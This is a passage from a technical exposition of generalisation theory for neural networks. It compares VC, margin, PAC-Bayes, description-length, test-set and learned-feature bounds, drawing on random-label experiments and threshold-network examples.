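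Consider a threshold unit with n weights that are all 1 or −1, a threshold of 0, and inputs equally likely to lie in every direction. About 2^(nH(x)) weight vectors differ from the correct one in a fraction x of their entries. The angle between such a vector and the correct one has cosine 1 − 2x, so its risk is r(x) = arccos(1 − 2x)/π. The expected number of these vectors that still fit after m examples is about

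2^(nH(x)) (1 − r(x))^m.

This shrinks to zero as n grows if m/n is greater than H(x)/(−log(1 − r(x))). The largest value of that ratio is about 1.45, at x ≈ 0.15. With more than 1.45 examples per weight, a large unit of this type therefore almost certainly has no imperfect function that fits the data, and its risk drops abruptly to zero. Kowalczyk and colleagues credit this threshold to Haussler, Kearns, Seung and Tishby (1994).

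For a moderate n, the last functions that the examples rule out are those with a single wrong weight. With 50 weights their risk is 0.09, so each further example reduces a given function's chance of surviving by 9%, and the curve falls exponentially. Cohn and Tesauro saw exponential curves with real weights, which leave no such gap between zero and the smallest nonzero risk, so this calculation does not fully account for their results.

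Kowalczyk and colleagues derive both kinds of curve from one formula, which groups the dichotomies of the sample by their number of errors. Changing a single parameter, which describes how evenly the dichotomies are spread over these groups, turns the curve from a 1/m decline into a sudden drop. They note that the usual VC bounds are vacuous up to about 12d examples, and that many practical training sets are no larger than this.

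The guarantee is still uninformative for a network that can shatter its training inputs, because log Π(m) then equals m and the bound of m/2 expected mistakes is no better than guessing. But the labels carry m bits only if the prior makes all labellings equally likely. If the prior favours a few of them, the labels carry much less information and the bound becomes useful.

### Fitting random labels

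In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether the labels or the training procedure keeps the gap small. They trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with a random label for every image, keeping the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. The table gives their results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. With the true labels, all four networks had a training error of zero.

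| Network | Weights | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about 1.3 million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes.

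A distribution-free guarantee must hold even when the labels are random. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the images and the training procedure has the same value for random labels as for true ones. For the Inception network, that value must be at least 0.90, the gap on random labels, although the gap on true labels is only 0.14. Improving the constants in such a bound therefore cannot make it explain the smaller gap.

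Explicit regularisation does not explain why the guarantee is loose either. Adding random cropping and weight decay lowered the Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on them. Most of the networks still fit random labels with weight decay, though the small AlexNet no longer converged.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks can shatter the training data, but they fitted too few of the possible labellings to show this. We can still draw a conclusion about the VC dimension. If we group the ten classes into two sets of five, each random label becomes a fair coin toss, and the Inception network fits these labels too. If the network could produce fewer than 5% of all such labellings, it would fit a single random one with probability below 5%. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a network that can produce at least 5% of the labellings of 50,000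 points has a VC dimension of at least 24,816. One successful run is therefore good evidence that the network can shatter about half as many points as there are images.

All the networks in these experiments used rectified linear units (ReLUs). The constructions along a curve show that threshold networks of similar size can also represent random labels, but finding the right weights by training is harder than showing that they exist. The binarised AlexNet could not reach zero training error even on the true ImageNet labels, so training may restrict threshold networks more than it restricts ReLU networks.

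Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the proportion randomised. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that if label noise gives even the best possible classifier a risk of q, a classifier with zero training error has a gap of at least q. A valid bound on that gap therefore cannot fall below q, however much data there is, even if the classifier's risk is close to the best possible.

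### The functions that training selects

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiments are evidence against the idea that training can reach only a small part of the class, with a much smaller VC dimension than the whole. If the reachable functions formed such a simple class, training on random labels would have left a large training error. But training on true labels could still reach only a small set of functions, and for linear models we know which function it selects.

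If a linear model has more weights than examples, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly. Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights after each example by a multiple of that example's input, so if it starts from zero, the weights are always a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such sum fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of all the weight vectors that do.

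Zhang and colleagues calculated this solution for MNIST using a kernel method, which applies a linear model to a very large set of fixed features. It fitted all the training labels and had a test error of 1.2%, which regularisation did not improve. But the small norm does not fully explain the low error. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose from about 220 to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

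This kind of selection helps explain why larger networks can do better. In 2015, Neyshabur and co-authors trained networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that test error kept falling after the networks were large enough to reach zero training error. Belkin and co-authors described a fuller pattern in 2019, now called double descent. As the class grows, test error first falls, then rises until the class can just fit the training data. Beyond that point it falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Enlarging the class adds functions that fit the data without removing any, so the smallest norm among those that fit cannot increase. The VC bound, however, grows with W.

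Belkin and co-authors found the same pattern in decision trees and ensembles. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Curth and co-authors showed in 2023 that for several of these methods the second descent disappears if one measures the size of the class by an effective number of parameters. Their analysis does not cover deep networks. There is less evidence for threshold networks. The larger of the two binarised digit networks had the lower test error, but it was also the only one trained with dropout, so size may not be the reason.

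### Pruning the class as far as possible

If training selects from a small set of functions, we could apply a uniform deviation bound to that set instead of the whole class. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed a case where this fails even for the smallest possible set. Taking the sign of their model's output gives a single threshold unit with its threshold fixed at 0.

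Each input consists of K informative coordinates x₁ and D noisy coordinates x₂, with D much larger than m. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The informative part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m, and the noisy part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, independent of the label. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example, which gives the weights

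w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = y⁽¹⁾x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + y⁽ᵐ⁾x₂⁽ᵐ⁾.

The unit classifies an input correctly if y times its weighted sum is positive. The informative part always contributes 4 to this product. On a training example, the noisy part contributes about 32 more, because w₂ contains that example's own noise. On a new example, the noisy part contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 32√(m/D). With D = 1,000m, the product is therefore about 36 on training examples and about 4 on new ones, both with a standard deviation of about 1. The training error is zero and the risk is about 0.004%.

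The same calculation gives a risk of 11% for D = 100m and 0.6% for D = 400m. Here the risk of a threshold unit falls as its number of weights grows further past m. The total noise stays the same but is spread over more directions, so the noise in a new example overlaps less with the noise in the weights.

If we flip the sign of the noisy part of every training example and keep the labels, the product becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the unit misclassifies all m altered examples. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered sample is exactly as likely as the original.

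A uniform deviation bound must hold for every function in the class at once, on all samples outside an exceptional set of probability δ. The tightest such bound covers only the functions that training produces from non-exceptional samples. When δ is at most 1/4, the exceptional set is too small to contain a member of every pair formed by a sample and its altered version, so both members of some pair are non-exceptional. The function learned from the original sample has a risk close to zero but misclassifies every point in the altered one, so the bound must be close to 1. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the tightest bound is at least 1 − ε whenever D is large enough for the true generalisation gap to be at most ε.

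They reproduced the effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the number of training examples, m, increased from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√m. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified all of it. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points.

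*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not contradict the theorem that learning requires uniform convergence. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every distribution, whereas their result concerns one algorithm and one distribution.

Nagarajan and Kolter point out that their argument depends on bounding the gap in both directions. Every function in the pruned class has low risk, and the bound is loose because some samples give a good function high error, which a user does not need to rule out. The argument would not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no existing technique that gives one, and they show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds do not. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

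### Bounding a nearby classifier instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that a uniform bound can still do most of the work if we apply it to a different classifier. They compare the learned function h with a surrogate Q and split the gap into three parts:

risk(h) − error(h) = [risk(h) − risk(Q)] + [risk(Q) − error(Q)] + [error(Q) − error(h)],

where "error" is training error. The surrogate should behave much like h but depend less on the details of the sample. A uniform bound then controls the middle term, and direct calculation controls the other two.

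The main example is a simplified version of the construction by Nagarajan and Kolter. The inputs are strings of 2s bits, all equally likely, and the correct label is 1 if at most half of the bits are 1. After training on m inputs, the learned function is wrong only on strings outside the sample that are the bitwise complement of a training input. A threshold network with m + 1 hidden units can compute any such function, using one unit for the correct rule and one for each exception. The class of functions that training can produce has VC dimension at least m, so VC bounds are vacuous even though the risk is at most m/2^(2s).

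To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues redraw the first k bits of every training input at random and average the resulting classifiers. This spreads each exception over 2^k strings, so the surrogate rarely errs on any one of them, and the opposite of the training sample no longer causes trouble. The average gap of the original function is then at most

(m − 1)/2^(2s) + 2√(ln 2) √m √((2s − k)m + 1) / 2^k.

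With 100 bits and 10,000 examples, redrawing 20 bits of each input gives a bound of 0.14, and redrawing 25 gives about 0.004. The bound therefore improves rapidly as the surrogate retains less information about the sample.

Their second example is linear regression with more weights than examples and noisy labels. They prove that no class of functions that contains the learned function with probability above 2/3 has a useful uniform bound. The surrogate is the smallest-norm solution for the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels, and a uniform bound for it does shrink with more data.

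The reply shows that uniform convergence can help explain generalisation even where applying it directly fails. The reply is less helpful for obtaining a guarantee for a trained network, because building the surrogates requires the noise-free labels or the input distribution.

### Why no measure works everywhere

A different approach is to look for a quantity, computed from the trained network, that predicts its gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 candidates on over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the usual training settings. Some candidates were promising, while others failed in surprising ways. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) applies a stricter test to 24 of these measures. Each measure must predict whether the gap grows or shrinks in every environment,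 not just on average across all comparisons. An environment varies one setting and holds the others fixed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but each of the 24 always predicted the wrong direction in at least one environment.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) proves that some such failures are unavoidable. The paper calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true risk for every distribution and every learning algorithm. When a class is large compared with the sample, no bound computed from the training set and the learned function can be uniformly tight.

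Suppose the class shatters M points, with M much larger than m, and the learner returns a function h that fits a training set of m of them. If h is correct on all M points, its risk is 0. If the correct function agrees with h on the training points but follows coin tosses elsewhere, the risk of h is close to 1/2. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so a valid bound must allow for the second and is therefore too high by about 1/2 in the first.

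A bound that also depends on the learning algorithm cannot be tight on all distributions if the algorithm does well on certain ones. Both theorems depend only on the size of the class, so they apply to threshold networks as well as to the networks in the experiments. They do not rule out bounds that are tight on the kinds of data people actually use but loose on others.

Li and Xu (2026) propose a bound of this type in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. They give each trained function its own measure of complexity, based on how many directions the outputs of each layer effectively occupy. In their experiments, the measure decreased as networks became larger, and most layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an effective rank near zero. However, the general theorem also involves the unknown distribution. A version that uses only the training sample needs an extra condition,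 and it is an open problem whether natural properties of the data imply that condition.

### Whether classical theory already has an explanation

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that the VC dimension does not explain how large networks generalise, but argues that other theory of similar age does. He replaces the hard limit on the class by a preference among its members. Choose a prior probability P(h) for each function in a countable class before seeing the data. Applying the union bound with failure probability δP(h) for each function gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

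risk(h) ≤ training error(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

for every h at once. A large class does no harm here as long as training ends at a function with a high prior probability. If the prior favours functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly proportional to the length of the compressed network.

Wilson also argues that models other than neural networks show the same puzzling behaviour. A degree-150 polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of each term fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, a classical statistical model, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues by fitting noisy labels perfectly and still predicting reasonably well.

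Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this moves the problem elsewhere. The VC theorems link the simplicity of a class to the size of the gap, whatever the data are like, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which depends on the language used to describe it. Wilson's bound holds for every prior, but it is small only if some function with high prior probability fits the data. Whether such a function exists depends on the problem, and calling the preference for it Occam's razor does not explain why one exists. They discuss several possible reasons, including the way people collect and organise data sets and the statistics of natural images. They also cite Teney and co-authors, who found that the preference for simple functions suits image classification but not all tasks, with tabular data as a counterexample.

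For Wilson's bound to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 with 50,000 examples, the trained version of the smaller binarised digit network must have a description of about 1,440 bits in a code fixed in advance. That is about 7,000 times shorter than the list of its one-bit weights. Only experiments can show whether training on digits produces networks that compress this far, but the bound is valid whether or not it does.

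## Choosing a bound that uses more than the architecture

A bound that takes account of the data, the trained weights or the training procedure can be far smaller than one based on the architecture alone. Each kind of bound has a drawback, though. It may use up examples, make training less accurate, or cover a modified version of the network instead of the one that training produced.

### Held-out examples

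The simplest method is to keep m examples out of training and count the trained network's errors on them. The network does not depend on these examples, so the number of errors k behaves like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the risk. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, bounds the risk by the largest p for which

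P(at most k heads in m tosses, each with probability p) ≥ δ.

This bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The smaller binarised digit network made 140 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images, so at 95% confidence its risk is at most 1.61%. The two-sided 95% interval is 1.18% to 1.65%. The larger network made 96 errors, which gives an upper bound of 1.14%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 2.6% for the smaller network, because it allows for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin. These figures apply to the original ten-digit task, since errors can be counted for any number of classes.

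A network that makes no errors on the test set has risk at most ln(1/δ)/m, or 0.03% here. Langford warns against the common practice of adding and subtracting two standard deviations, which gives an interval of zero width in this case.

One test set can be used to bound the risk of many networks if none of them was trained on it. For 1,000 networks, the union bound replaces δ with δ/1,000. If the best network makes 140 errors, this correction raises the bound on its risk only from 1.61% to 1.92%.

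The drawback is that the held-out examples cannot be used for training. Langford points out that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, adding them to the training set would lower the risk from 0.5 to 0. The bound also does not explain why the network generalises, since a lookup table with 140 errors would get the same bound. Nobody can calculate the bound before training, so it cannot be used to decide how many examples to collect.

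### Margins and the size of the weights

The VC guarantee uses only the sign of a network's output. Many training algorithms also push the output towards the label, which is 1 or −1 here. Let f(x) be the output before taking its sign, and call yf(x) the margin of an example x with label y. If γ is below 1, an example with margin below γ has a squared error above (1 − γ)². So if the average squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the examples have a margin below 0.5.

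Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number when most margins are large. He used the fat-shattering dimension, fat(γ), instead of the VC dimension. fat(γ) is the size of the largest set of points for which the class can produce every labelling with each output at least γ above or below a reference level fixed for that point.

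The conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives explicit constants. For a γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of every function in the class is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ plus

√( 2 (D ln(50em/D) log(1250m) + ln(4/δ)) / m ), where D = fat(γ/16).

Suppose a sigmoid network has one hidden layer and inputs between −B and B, and the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A. Then fat(γ) is at most of order B²A⁶(log n)/γ⁴, up to further logarithmic factors, however many hidden units there are. Doubling A multiplies this bound by 64. Bartlett saw the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, which keep weights small.

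The result does not carry over directly to threshold units. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold of a hidden threshold unit by 0.001 leaves its output unchanged, so a limit on the size of these weights excludes no functions. Bartlett's proof needs hidden units whose output changes by at most a constant times the change in their weighted sum. A threshold unit violates this condition at its jump.

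The output weights still matter, because f(x) is the weighted sum before the final threshold. If their absolute values add up to at most A, a network with one layer of hidden threshold units has a fat-shattering dimension of order A²n/γ², up to logarithmic factors. This improves on an earlier bound by Gurvits and Koiran, which had n² in place of n. The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units k, whereas the VC dimension is at least kn + 1. In deeper threshold networks, however, the VC dimension of the part below the output unit replaces n in the bound, so small weights help only in the last layer.

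Suppose that 2,048 hidden units vote with equal weight and the correct class gets at least 60% of the vote on every training example. With A = 1, the margin γ is then at least 0.2, so A²n/γ² is at most 25n, compared with a VC dimension of at least 2,048n. But the theorem uses γ/16 instead of γ, which raises 25n to 6,400n, or about 5 million for 784 pixels, before including the constant and the logarithms. With 60,000 examples, the theorem is vacuous once D reaches 102.

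Later versions have better constants, but Dziugaite and Roy found that the best bounds of this kind for ReLU networks were still vacuous for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent on real data. Work on these bounds continues in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026), where one step of the proof combines a separate class of functions for each hidden unit and depends on the number of units only through a logarithm.

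### The PAC-Bayes theorem

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution Q over networks. The user classifies each input with a network freshly drawn from Q. The training error q and risk p of this randomised classifier are the averages, under Q, of the networks' training errors and risks.

Before seeing the data, the user fixes another distribution P, the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q has moved from it, and is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

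kl(q‖p) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m,

where kl(q‖p) is the divergence between tosses of two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p, or (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q ln(q/p). Solving numerically for the largest possible p gives the bound on risk. A weaker but simpler form is

p ≤ q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m ).

Langford proves a version with m + 1 in place of 2√m. For a fixed network h and a given sample, let π be the probability that a fresh sample of the same size would give h the same number of errors. The average of 1/π over samples is at most m + 1, because each of the m + 1 possible numbers of errors contributes its probability times the inverse of that probability, which is at most 1. The same bound holds after averaging over networks drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, for all but a fraction δ of samples, the average of 1/π over P is at most (m + 1)/δ.

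Because a divergence is never negative, the average of ln(1/π) over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of 1/π over P. By a Chernoff bound, ln(1/π) is at least m times the kl-divergence between the training error and risk of h. Since kl is convex, the average of ln(1/π) over Q is at least m·kl(q‖p). Combining this with the upper bound completes the proof.

If Q puts all its probability on one network h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the theorem gives nearly the same bound as Wilson's. Spreading Q over many networks helps because the divergence can then be finite even when the weights are real numbers and every network has prior probability zero.

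### One threshold unit with random weights

A threshold unit shows how this works. Let P be the standard Gaussian distribution over its weights, and let Q be the same distribution shifted so that its mean is w. Then KL(Q‖P) = ‖w‖²/2, which does not depend on the number of weights. For a weight vector v drawn from Q, the sum v·x is Gaussian with mean w·x and standard deviation ‖x‖. The average output, with outputs of 1 and −1, is therefore

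erf( w·x / (√2 ‖x‖) ),

where erf is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1.

Making w longer reduces the chance that the noise changes an output, but increases the divergence. The theorem holds for every length, so the user can choose the best one after training. Suppose the normalised margin y(w·x)/(‖w‖‖x‖) is 0.1 for all 60,000 training examples. With ‖w‖ = 33, the randomised unit has a training error of 0.05% and a divergence of 544.5, and its risk is at most 1.1% at 95% confidence. With a normalised margin of 0.01, the best bound is 32%. The VC bound for one unit that makes no training errors on MNIST images is 23%, whatever the margin.

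For a single unit, we can also bound the risk of the trained unit itself. If the unit with weights w misclassifies an input, at least half of the random units do too, so its risk is at most twice that of the randomised unit, which gives a bound of 2.2% in the first example. For networks, this argument bounds the risk of classifying by the sign of the random networks' average output, which can differ from the output of the network with the mean weights.

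### Training threshold networks with a PAC-Bayes bound

Letarte and colleagues extended the calculation to networks. The five hidden units of the running network have 32 possible output patterns. The probability of each pattern is a product of five factors, one per unit, and each factor changes smoothly with that unit's weights. For a given pattern, the average output of the output unit is again an erf. The average network's output is exactly the sum of these 32 averages, each multiplied by the probability of its pattern. Its derivatives are not zero, so gradient descent can minimise the PAC-Bayes bound directly. With 100 hidden units there would be 2^100 patterns, so Letarte and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling.

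The experiments used two kinds of prior P. The first was centred on the random weights from which training started. The second was set by training on half of the data without regard to the bound, and the bound was then computed from the other half only. The table gives test errors and 95% bounds for the averaged network. The published bounds apply to the average error of the random networks, so the table doubles them.

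| Task | Training examples | Random prior: test error | Random prior: bound | Trained prior: test error | Trained prior: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web advertisements | 2,459 | 16.8% | 41% | 3.3% | 12% |
| Income from census data | 36,631 | 16.3% | 43% | 15.4% | 33% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 11,377 | 0.7% | 8.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Digits 0–4 and 5–9 | 52,500 | 5.2% | 32% | 2.7% | 6.6% |

These guarantees are useful, whereas the VC bound for the digit tasks is vacuous for networks with two or more hidden units unless they make very few training errors. A test-set bound is still better. On the last task, Letarte and colleagues had 17,500 test examples, which give an upper bound of 2.9% on the risk of the network with the trained prior.

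Optimising the bound with a random prior also made the networks less accurate. When Letarte and colleagues minimised only the training loss with weight decay, the test error on the last task was 1.9%, but the bound was vacuous. The trained prior helps because Q can stay close to a network that already works, which keeps the divergence small.

In networks with several hidden layers, the method of Letarte and colleagues treats each unit as if it had its own copy of everything below it. With three hidden layers of 100 units, the divergence then counts every change in a first-layer weight 10,000 times. Fortier-Dubois and colleagues avoid this by calculating the probability of every pattern in each layer from the probabilities in the layer below. Computing time grows linearly with depth but exponentially with width, and their implementation ran out of memory above 13 units per layer.

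In *Differentiable PAC–Bayes Objectives with Partially Aggregated Neural Networks*, Biggs and Guedj (2021) average exactly over the output unit's weights and sample the hidden units' outputs. This method works at larger widths and counts each weight once. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100 units on all 60,000 MNIST training images, again separating the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Their objective was the training error plus KL(Q‖P)/λ, with λ either fixed at 60,000 or adjusted during training.

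| Network | Test error | Bound | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three threshold layers, λ fixed | 8.7% | 21.7% | Randomised network |
| Three threshold layers, λ adjusted | 6.9% | 22.6% | Randomised network |
| Three ReLU layers, λ fixed | 6.5% | 15.5% | Randomised network |
| One threshold layer, method of Letarte and colleagues | 5.3% | 40.8% | Averaged network |
| Three ReLU layers, ordinary training | 1.8% | none | – |

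Estimating all the gradients by sampling gave only vacuous bounds because the estimates were too noisy. Biggs and Guedj suggest that less noisy gradients lead to a solution closer to the starting point, and therefore a smaller divergence. They leave open why ordinary training generalises so much better than training with the bound.

### Returning to a single network

The same approach works for ordinary networks after training. *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (2021) describes the method of Dziugaite and Roy, which starts from the weights found by stochastic gradient descent and adjusts a Gaussian distribution around them to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. The method works if a large region around the trained weights contains equally good networks. Dziugaite and Roy obtained what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights, but these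 bounds apply to the randomised network, whose weights are drawn from the Gaussian.

Several papers have tried to transfer such bounds to the network without noise. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) does this for any classifier whose behaviour changes little when noise disturbs its weights. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) bounds the difference between the noisy and noise-free losses for smooth activation functions. It covers networks with erf units, which are smoothed threshold units, but not networks with a hard threshold. Its bounds are still too large for practical use, so the paper compares them at a sample size much larger than the true one to avoid vacuous values.

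### Description length

If a network can be written down in few bits, there are few networks it could have been. To make this precise, fix a code before seeing the data in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and let b be the length in bits of the codeword for a network h. A string of fair coin tosses begins with this codeword with probability 2^(−b). Since it cannot begin with two different codewords, these probabilities add up to at most 1 over all networks, so we can use them as P(h) in Wilson's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the code satisfies

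risk ≤ training error + √( (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

For a network without training errors, the bound is (b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m.

The cap of bW on the VC dimension requires a precision fixed in advance, but here the user can choose it after training. For the running network, suppose the first 5 bits of the code specify a precision from 1 to 32 bits, and the 61 weights follow at that precision. With 10,000 examples, 8-bit weights give a description of 493 bits and a gap of at most 13.1 percentage points, while 4-bit weights give 249 bits and a gap of at most 9.4 points. Rounding from 8 bits to 4 improves the guarantee if it raises the training error by less than about 3.8 points. The guarantee applies to the rounded network, and it extends to the original only if rounding does not change the network's outputs.

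Larger networks need much stronger compression. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units, one-bit weights and 8-bit thresholds takes 79,308 bits to describe, which limits the generalisation gap to 68 percentage points with 60,000 examples. If pruning leaves 1,000 of the 78,400 input connections, recording their positions takes about 7,720 bits, but the total description falls to about 9,650 bits and the limit on the gap falls to 24 points.

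The divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound plays the same role as b ln 2. The randomised threshold network of Biggs and Guedj with adjusted λ had a divergence of 5,561, equivalent to 8,023 bits, or 0.08 bits for each of its 98,801 weights. Noise makes the divergence this small because precision that the noise destroys does not add to it.

Langford proves that nobody can improve the description-length bound much without using more information than m, δ, P(h) and the number of training errors. In his example, each input coordinate is an independent noisy copy of the label, and each function outputs one coordinate. If the noise makes each function's risk equal to the bound, the bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², almost the δ it allows.

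The description-length bound is rarely tighter than a test-set bound. Compared with holding out a fifth of the data, and with equal error rates, it is smaller only for descriptions of up to 17 bits at 95% confidence, whatever the size of the data set. However, holding out data can make the network worse, which matters most when data are scarce. Langford reports that for decision trees the description-length bound was always non-vacuous, and on the smaller data sets it was sometimes better than the test-set bound. The description recorded the choices the learning algorithm made in response to the data.

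### Language models

Lotfi and co-authors obtained non-vacuous description-length bounds for some language models by training only a small set of parameters and storing them in few bits. A language model's usual loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the correct next word a probability close to zero. They capped the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution. The guarantee covers the compressed model, not one trained in the ordinary way.

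Labiad and colleagues apply the idea to the record of training instead of the weights. Since b yes-or-no comparisons lead to at most 2^b final models, b bits are enough to describe the final model. The guarantee covers that model itself, without rounding or noise. In experiments limited to a few hundred evaluations, tuning with such comparisons consistently improved Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B on school mathematics problems.

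With 10,000 examples, 3,000 comparisons in one sequence allow a gap of up to 32 percentage points. Splitting them into ten separate runs of 300 limits the gap for the best resulting model to 10.3 points, because each run can end in at most 2^300 models, and all ten together in at most 10 × 2^300. The starting model must not depend on the tuning examples, so the guarantee does not hold if pretraining included them. It also covers only the task those examples come from, not the rest of the model's behaviour.

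### Bounds based on learned features

Li and Xu aim for a bound that covers the trained network without compressing it or adding noise. They start from a bound close to the description-length bound, but replace P(h) with the total prior probability of all functions close to h, which can be positive even if P(h) is zero. They define the distance between two functions as the difference between their generalisation gaps, which depends on the unknown distribution.

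For fully connected networks, they derive a bound on the gap of the form

√( (1/m) Σ (dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁) rᵢ₋₁ ),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here dᵢ is the width of layer i, and rᵢ₋₁ is the effective dimension of the outputs of the layer before it, roughly the number of directions in which those outputs vary appreciably across the data.

For a network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 2,048 units and one output, the widths in this sum total 13,073. With 50,000 examples, an effective dimension of 1 in every layer would give 0.51, so a useful guarantee needs effective dimensions well below 1. Li and Xu measured values near zero in most layers of a ResNet, but a user still cannot calculate a guarantee because the extra condition needed to compute the bound from the training sample has not been proved.

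### Which bound to use

For a user who needs to bound a trained network's error and can spare a few thousand examples, a test set is the best choice. If every example is needed for training, a PAC-Bayes or description-length bound can give a useful guarantee, provided the user is willing to deploy the randomised, averaged or compressed network that it covers. The VC bound is the only one in the table that a user can calculate before seeing any data and that holds for whatever weights training finds.

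| Bound | Main term in the gap | What it requires | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | √(ln(1/δ)/2m), or the exact binomial limit | Examples kept out of training | Trained network | Digits: 1.40% test error, risk at most 1.61% |
| VC | √(8 ln Π(2m)/m) | A fixed architecture | Trained network | Digits: useful for at most two hidden units |
| Margin | √(fat(γ/16)/m), times logarithms | Large margins and small weights; for threshold units, only output weights count | Trained network | Digits: vacuous |
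| PAC-Bayes | √(KL(Q‖P)/2m) | A prior fixed before seeing the data used in the bound | Randomised or averaged network | Digits: 2.7% test error, risk at most 6.6% |
| Description length | √(b ln 2/2m) | A code fixed in advance | Compressed network | Running network with 4-bit weights and 10,000 examples: gap at most 9.4 points |
| Counting comparisons | √(b ln 2/2m) | Tuning by comparisons only, from an independent starting model | Tuned model | 300 comparisons and 10,000 examples: gap at most about 10 points |
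| Learned features | √(Σ (dᵢ + dᵢ₋₁) rᵢ₋₁/m), times constants and logarithms | Low effective dimensions and an unproved condition | Trained network | No computable guarantee yet |
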